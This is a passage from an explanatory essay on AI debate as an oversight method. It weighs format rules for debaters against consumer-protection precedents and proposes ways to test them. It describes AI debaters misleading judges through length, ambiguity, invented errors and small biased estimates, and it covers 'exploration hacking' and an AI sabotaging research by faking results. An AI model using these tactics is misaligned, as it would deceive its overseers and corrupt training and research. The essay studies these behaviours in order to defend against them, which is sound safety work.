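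Like the four-tariff rule, the limit on fragility removes some good options along with the bad ones, since an honest debater whose only argument is a fragile proof will lose. The protocol also assumes that everyone agrees in advance how subclaims support a conclusion, and that the judge can easily recognise a valid breakdown of a claim. Bob can check whether each of the 90 papers says what Alice claims. But if Alice also chose which papers to count, the majority may be very weak evidence, and random checks won't reveal the problem.

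### Choosing among true claims

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can use the debate to influence the judge's opinion on a question that nobody debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the owner neglected its maintenance. Every statement may be accurate, but the judge also comes away with an opinion about who is to blame.

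Holland and colleagues study this in a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater reports a probability at every step and the other can challenge it. No estimate is exact, so the rules have to allow small errors. A debater can therefore shift each report in the same direction by too little for a challenge to succeed, and over a long debate these shifts can together convey a lot of information. The result is theoretical and concerns how much information the debate contains, whether or not a judge notices it.

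They propose widening the cross-examination so that the opponent can challenge the average error over many reports. An error of one percentage point in a single estimate could easily be chance, but the same error in the same direction a hundred times is much harder to explain by chance. The wider check limits how far a debater can shift its estimates in one direction and still win, but it gives the judge more work. It applies only to persistent numerical shifts, so a debater could still choose the maintenance records over other equally good proof that the bridge is unsafe.

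## Whether the consumer precedents carry over to debate

To conclude from the consumer evidence that format rules would help in debate, one needs four premises:

1. Debaters, like firms, gain from complexity.
2. Some consumer rules reduced the harm that firms did with it.
3. The conditions under which those rules worked also hold in debate.
4. Where a debate rule still leaves room for complexity, either the complexity does not help a dishonest debater or someone can check it.

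This argument is a reconstruction, because the debate researchers discussed so far do not defend their rules by pointing to banks or energy companies. No measurements exist for most of the claims in the last two premises.

### What debaters gain from complexity

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic without a word limit, and it won almost every debate by writing at length. Telling it to behave better had little effect. The standard prompt asked the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

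But complexity is not always the easiest way to win. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was easier than defending a wrong answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

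These results limit the premise but don't refute it. Kenton and colleagues' model could learn to solve many of the problems, so giving the right answer was a realistic way to win, which it isn't when neither debater can answer the question. And when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them. A debater therefore has most to gain from confusing the judge when the judge is weak or the truth is hard to find, and those are the cases debate is meant for.

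### Whether the successful rules are the right kind

Some consumer rules reduced harm. The CARD Act's fee limits saved cardholders money. But Britain's four-tariff rule made little visible difference to customers, and Mexico's fee index encouraged firms to raise a charge that the index underweighted.

A fee cap directly reduces the harm, because customers keep whatever is cut from a late fee unless the bank takes it back. Limiting the length of an argument does not necessarily prevent any error. The debate equivalent of a fee cap would be a limit on how often the judge is wrong, which nobody can enforce without knowing the right answers. Willis's proposal to regulate results has the same problem in debate.

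The Massachusetts health plans are a closer precedent, because the exchange standardised the plans but let insurers set their own premiums, and buyers still seem to have gained. However, the regulator knew roughly what a health plan has to do when it chose the seven designs, whereas a debate protocol's designer has to fix the form of an argument before knowing what the question will require.

The best reply to this objection comes from debate itself. Kenton and colleagues' word limits kept the judge fairly reliable while the debaters trained against it, even though words are not harmful in themselves. However, this result comes from one task, with only one or two training runs for each limit.

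### Two reasons why harm comes back

One cause of offset is the need to replace lost income, which might lead a bank to raise its annual fee after a cap on late fees.

The other is substitution, which happens when a firm can do the same job by different means. The Mexican pension firms, for example, had lost no income when they raised their balance fees.

Only substitution applies to debate, since a debater has no income to replace. If a word limit stops a debater from wearing the judge down with a long argument, the debater will turn to ambiguity only if ambiguity has some of the same effect on the judge. The offsets that economists estimated for card fees depend heavily on how firms respond to lost income, so they are not forecasts for debate.

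Here is an invented example of substitution. A dishonest debater has ten units of effort to divide between making its argument long (L) and making it ambiguous (A). Its persuasiveness is

√L + √A,

so each extra unit spent on a tactic adds less than the one before. The best split is five and five, which gives a persuasiveness of 4.47.

Suppose a rule now caps length at one unit. If the debater did nothing else, its persuasiveness would fall to √1 + √5, or 3.24. Instead it moves the other four units of effort from length to ambiguity, which gives √1 + √9, or 4.00. All of the blocked effort has moved, but the debater is still less persuasive than it was before the cap. The cap initially removed 1.24, and shifting that effort restored 0.76, offsetting 62% of the loss.

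The offset depends on how well one tactic replaces the other:

| How length and ambiguity combine | Persuasiveness without the cap | With the cap, before adapting | With the cap, after adapting | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fully replaces the other: L + A | 10 | 6 | 10 | 100% |
| Each has diminishing returns: √L + √A | 4.47 | 3.24 | 4.00 | 62% |
| Each works better with the other: √(L × A) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 28% |

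The debater became less persuasive in two of the three cases, but researchers who saw ambiguity rise from five units to nine could easily conclude that the cap had failed.

Persuasiveness also differs from the judge's error rate. In the middle row, if the judge believes any argument that scores above 4.2, the cap prevents the error even after the debater adapts. If the threshold is 3.9 instead, the debater wins again as soon as it adapts, which cancels the cap's entire reduction in errors (a 100% offset).

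A cap can even backfire if a debater is still learning. A debater that habitually puts eight units into length and two into ambiguity has a persuasiveness of 4.24. Capping length at five units would push it to the best split, five units on each, and raise its persuasiveness to 4.47.

### More obfuscation, but less harm

A laboratory market shows the same gap between sellers' tactics and harm to buyers. In *Putting on a Tight Leash and Levelling Playing Field* (Gu and Wenzel, 2015), 168 people played sellers in competing pairs, and a computer played 100 buyers who each bought one unit. Each seller first chose whether to obfuscate, which was free and stopped some buyers from comparing prices, and then set a price between 0 and 100. Buyers who could compare prices chose the cheaper seller. Of those who couldn't, 90% bought from the more prominent seller and 10% from its rival, whatever the prices.

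Each seller that obfuscated confused 40 buyers without consumer protection and only 20 with it. In theory, the total number of confused buyers should have been 40 either way. The prominent seller would obfuscate in both cases, since most confused buyers went to it, but the other seller would obfuscate only with protection.

The smaller seller relies on winning buyers who can compare prices, so whether it obfuscates depends on how many of them remain. Without protection, only 20 remain if both sellers obfuscate. Gu and Wenzel's formula predicts that the smaller seller then earns about 2,190 points, compared with 2,400 if it stays transparent. With protection, 60 remain if both sellers obfuscate. Obfuscating too now raises the smaller seller's expected profit from about 1,510 points to 2,400, mainly because both sellers can charge more when fewer buyers compare prices.

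The results for the last ten of 25 rounds were better for buyers than the theory predicted:

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| How often the prominent seller obfuscated | 97% | 94% |
| How often the other seller obfuscated | 7% | 43% |
| Confused buyers out of 100 | 41.6 | 27.4 |
| Average price paid | 69.0 | 50.5 |

The less prominent seller obfuscated six times as often, yet buyers paid much less. If both sellers had obfuscated as often as before, protection would have cut the number of confused buyers to 20.8. Displacement raised it to 27.4, an offset of about 32%. The long-run offset may be larger, because the less prominent sellers were still learning. By the end, they obfuscated more than 60% of the time, which would put the offset close to half.

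Gu and Wenzel suggest that some participants cared about falling behind. With protection in place, obfuscating raised the smaller seller's average profit by about 610 points but its rival's by about 1,970. A participant who disliked that gap might have chosen not to obfuscate, even though it meant earning less.

Zero-sum scoring rewards a debater only for doing better than its opponent, so the two sides cannot both gain at the judge's expense, and neither has a reason to use a tactic that helps the other more. This removes the smaller seller's motive for obfuscating but not the prominent seller's. The prominent seller gained more than its rival from confusion and obfuscated nearly every time. A dishonest debater is in a similar position, because confusion helps it and hurts its honest opponent.

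In another version of the experiment, the prominent seller received only 60% of the confused buyers. The smaller seller then obfuscated 58% of the time, and the number of confused buyers rose to 61.1. The smaller seller obfuscated because confusion let both sellers raise their prices. Debaters have no shared gain of that kind, so this result gives little reason to expect more obfuscation in debates between two equally strong copies of a model.

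The protection in this experiment weakened the only form of obfuscation available. A format rule usually restricts one tactic and leaves others unrestricted, so displacement could be greater in debate.

*Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020) compares policies that make buyers harder to confuse with policies that make obfuscation more expensive for firms. In its model, the first kind can lead firms to obfuscate more and can even leave buyers worse off, while the second kind always reduces obfuscation. A debate protocol could similarly give the judge a glossary or penalise debaters for extra words, as Kenton and colleagues did. The model only weakly supports choosing the penalty, though, because its firms can benefit from helping a rival and debaters would not. Buyers in the model avoid offers they don't understand, so a firm that obfuscates sends customers to its rival, which then competes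 less fiercely on price.

### Where debate is easier to regulate than a market

A debater has an opponent that gains from exposing its mistakes, but the results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does.

The critic may have to keep learning alongside the solver. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, debate worked no better with a critic that was not trained alongside the solver than with no critic. Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from selecting stronger critiques, and an ordinary prompted critic was enough on most questions. These findings may differ because Arcadia Alignment did not train its models. If so, a better critic may matter only after the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one.

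Researchers can also revise and retest a debate rule much faster than a regulator can revise and retest a consumer rule. Nobody could isolate the effect of Ofgem's four-tariff limit, but in debate the same models can argue the same questions with and without a rule. Arcadia Alignment's method costs about $500 a question for the debaters and $3 for the judge, so a trial with 28 questions would cost about $14,000.

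### Where it is harder

Training also helps debaters find gaps in a rule, and a trick that works once may work on many questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with only a fifth of the training problems. The solver's results on new problems fell a good deal when it learned from the right answers, but the reward it earned on new problems fell much less when it learned from the judge's verdicts. They concluded that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does. This may be because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics.

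Honest debaters may also need the complexity that a rule removes. A bank can offer a good credit card without a $40 late fee, but a debater may be unable to defend a true answer in 100 words. Some true answers can't be defended at any length, as with the physicist whose intuition came from long experience. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the same problem for AI research, where a good sense of which projects will work may be hard to justify step by step.

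### What debate assumes about training

The safety case sketch describes what developers would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument depends on these assumptions about its training:

- **Convergence.** Training brings both debaters close to an equilibrium, a point at which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
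- **Exploration.** Neither debater deliberately avoids a successful strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. The sketch calls this behaviour *exploration hacking*.
- **A game that rewards honesty.** Obfuscated arguments do not win, and small errors in subclaims do not overturn conclusions.
- **Good human judgement.** Judges may make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many debates, but few systematic ones.
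- **Continued training.** The system goes on training while in use, so its behaviour does not drift.

The sketch concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee exploration, and there is only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the right equilibrium.

A format rule tested before the debaters converge may look better than it is, because they have not yet found its gaps. The same would happen if a debater held back its best trick. Debaters that continued training would keep searching for gaps after the test, so a rule that passes once needs further checks while it is in use.

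A rule can satisfy the fourth premise without closing every gap, even though language offers endless ways to confuse people. In the ten-unit example, the cap helps as long as the remaining tactic is a poor enough replacement. A gap also does less damage if the opponent can point it out in terms the judge can check. Whether either condition holds depends on the particular rule.

### A limit of ten subclaims

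A debate rule could limit each side to ten subclaims and require a quotation for each, which software would check against the source. The judge would have a short list to read and could trust that every quotation was real. The rule would probably stop a debater from winning with a large number of minor points or with invented evidence.

Suppose the question is whether a medical trial showed that a drug shortens hospital stays. A dishonest debater could still add complexity in these places:

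| Place | Invented example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a subclaim | "The drug shortened stays and was safe" comes with a quotation about length of stay only. | The opponent can point out that nothing supports the second half. |
| Between a quotation and its subclaim | "Stays fell by two days" describes the whole hospital, not the patients who took the drug. | The opponent can quote the sentence before it. |
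| Between subclaims | "Recovered" means "went home" in one subclaim and "had no symptoms" in another. | Cross-examination can fix what the word means. |
| Between the list and the conclusion | All ten subclaims are true, but the patients who took the drug were younger. | The opponent can say so, if it can support this with a quotation and has a subclaim left. |

The safety case sketch warns that words can change meaning between subclaims. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time might never notice. The sketch adds that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, does not prevent this.

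Most of the complexity would probably go to the first and last places in the table. A misleading quotation is risky for a debater because the opponent can expose it with one more quotation. A broad subclaim is safer, especially if neither side knows where its flaw is. If a false conclusion rests on 1,024 small steps, as in the logic construction described earlier, ten subclaims must cover about 102 steps each. This makes the list much shorter without making the flaw easier to find. A word limit on each subclaim would make it harder to fit in so many steps, though a debater could still refer to a long argument by a short name.

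Format rules would put some honest debaters at a disadvantage. A true answer might need 15 separate steps or depend on a calculation that appears in no source. An opponent might need to point out that a text omits something, which no quotation can prove. Exempting objections from the quotation requirement would solve that last problem, but it would also give dishonest critics more freedom.

A reasonable guess is that the rule would reduce errors on questions that can be answered from a few passages and increase them on questions that need a long chain of reasoning. None of the experiments described so far has tested this combination of limits.

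### How to test the limit

Researchers could test this prediction with questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Some questions should take only a few steps to solve and others more than ten. During training and testing, each debater would have to defend an assigned answer, which would be wrong half the time. Otherwise the judge might make fewer errors simply because the debaters had learned to solve more problems. The test questions should be new to the debaters.

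The test needs one set of debaters trained without the rule and another trained with it. The first set should argue both with and without the rule, to show what the rule does before anyone adapts. Here are some invented results for 1,000 answers in each group, half of them wrong:

| Debaters | Rule during the test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
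| Trained without the rule | No | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Trained without the rule | Yes | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Trained with the rule | Yes | 150 | 80 | 230 |

The rule at first prevents 40 errors, but 30 return after the debaters adapt, so the offset is 75%. Counting only the wrong answers the judge accepted would overstate the rule's benefit. That number falls by 30, but the judge rejects 20 more right answers, so total errors fall by only 10.

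A difference of 10 errors in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. At these error rates, a reliable test would need about 28,000 debates in each group to detect a one-point difference, but only about 1,000 to detect a five-point one. Using the same questions in every group would reduce these numbers. Each group also needs several separate training runs, because debaters may learn a trick in one run that they don't learn in another.

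Another group could use the same total number of words without the ten-subclaim structure. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from the length limit rather than the list or the quotations.

Training has to last long enough for the debaters to exploit the rule. Kenton and colleagues checked their debaters' progress by pitting versions from slightly different stages of training against each other. After about 40% of the training, later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones. Researchers could then freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent soon starts winning far more often, the earlier training had missed something. The safety case sketch suggests this check for exploration hacking.

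Arcadia Alignment's method takes fewer resources and would be useful for rejecting bad rules before this stage. Because it involves no training, it may miss tactics that debaters would develop only over a long run, and it can't show whether debaters who learn a trick on one question would use it on others. A rule that fails this trial probably isn't worth training on, but passing would not be enough to show that the rule works.

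Researchers should also record where the complexity goes, for example by counting the separate assertions in each subclaim. This would help them improve the rule, but they should use the judge's total errors to determine whether it worked. In Gu and Wenzel's experiment, someone who counted only how often sellers obfuscated would have rejected a policy that greatly reduced prices.

Human judges should take part as well, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on weaker models. Each of their participants judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't affect their verdicts. This design makes human tests expensive because every verdict needs a new participant. The study collected 507 human verdicts across five experiments, and even a comparison of two groups that used all of them would reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points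 or more.

A rule could pass every part of this test and still fail on the questions debate is meant for, which are those nobody can yet answer. The safety case sketch raises the same concern about testing judges on mathematics. One partial remedy is to debate the results of real experiments before they are published. Neither the judge nor the researchers would know the answer during the debate, and the results would later show which verdicts were wrong.
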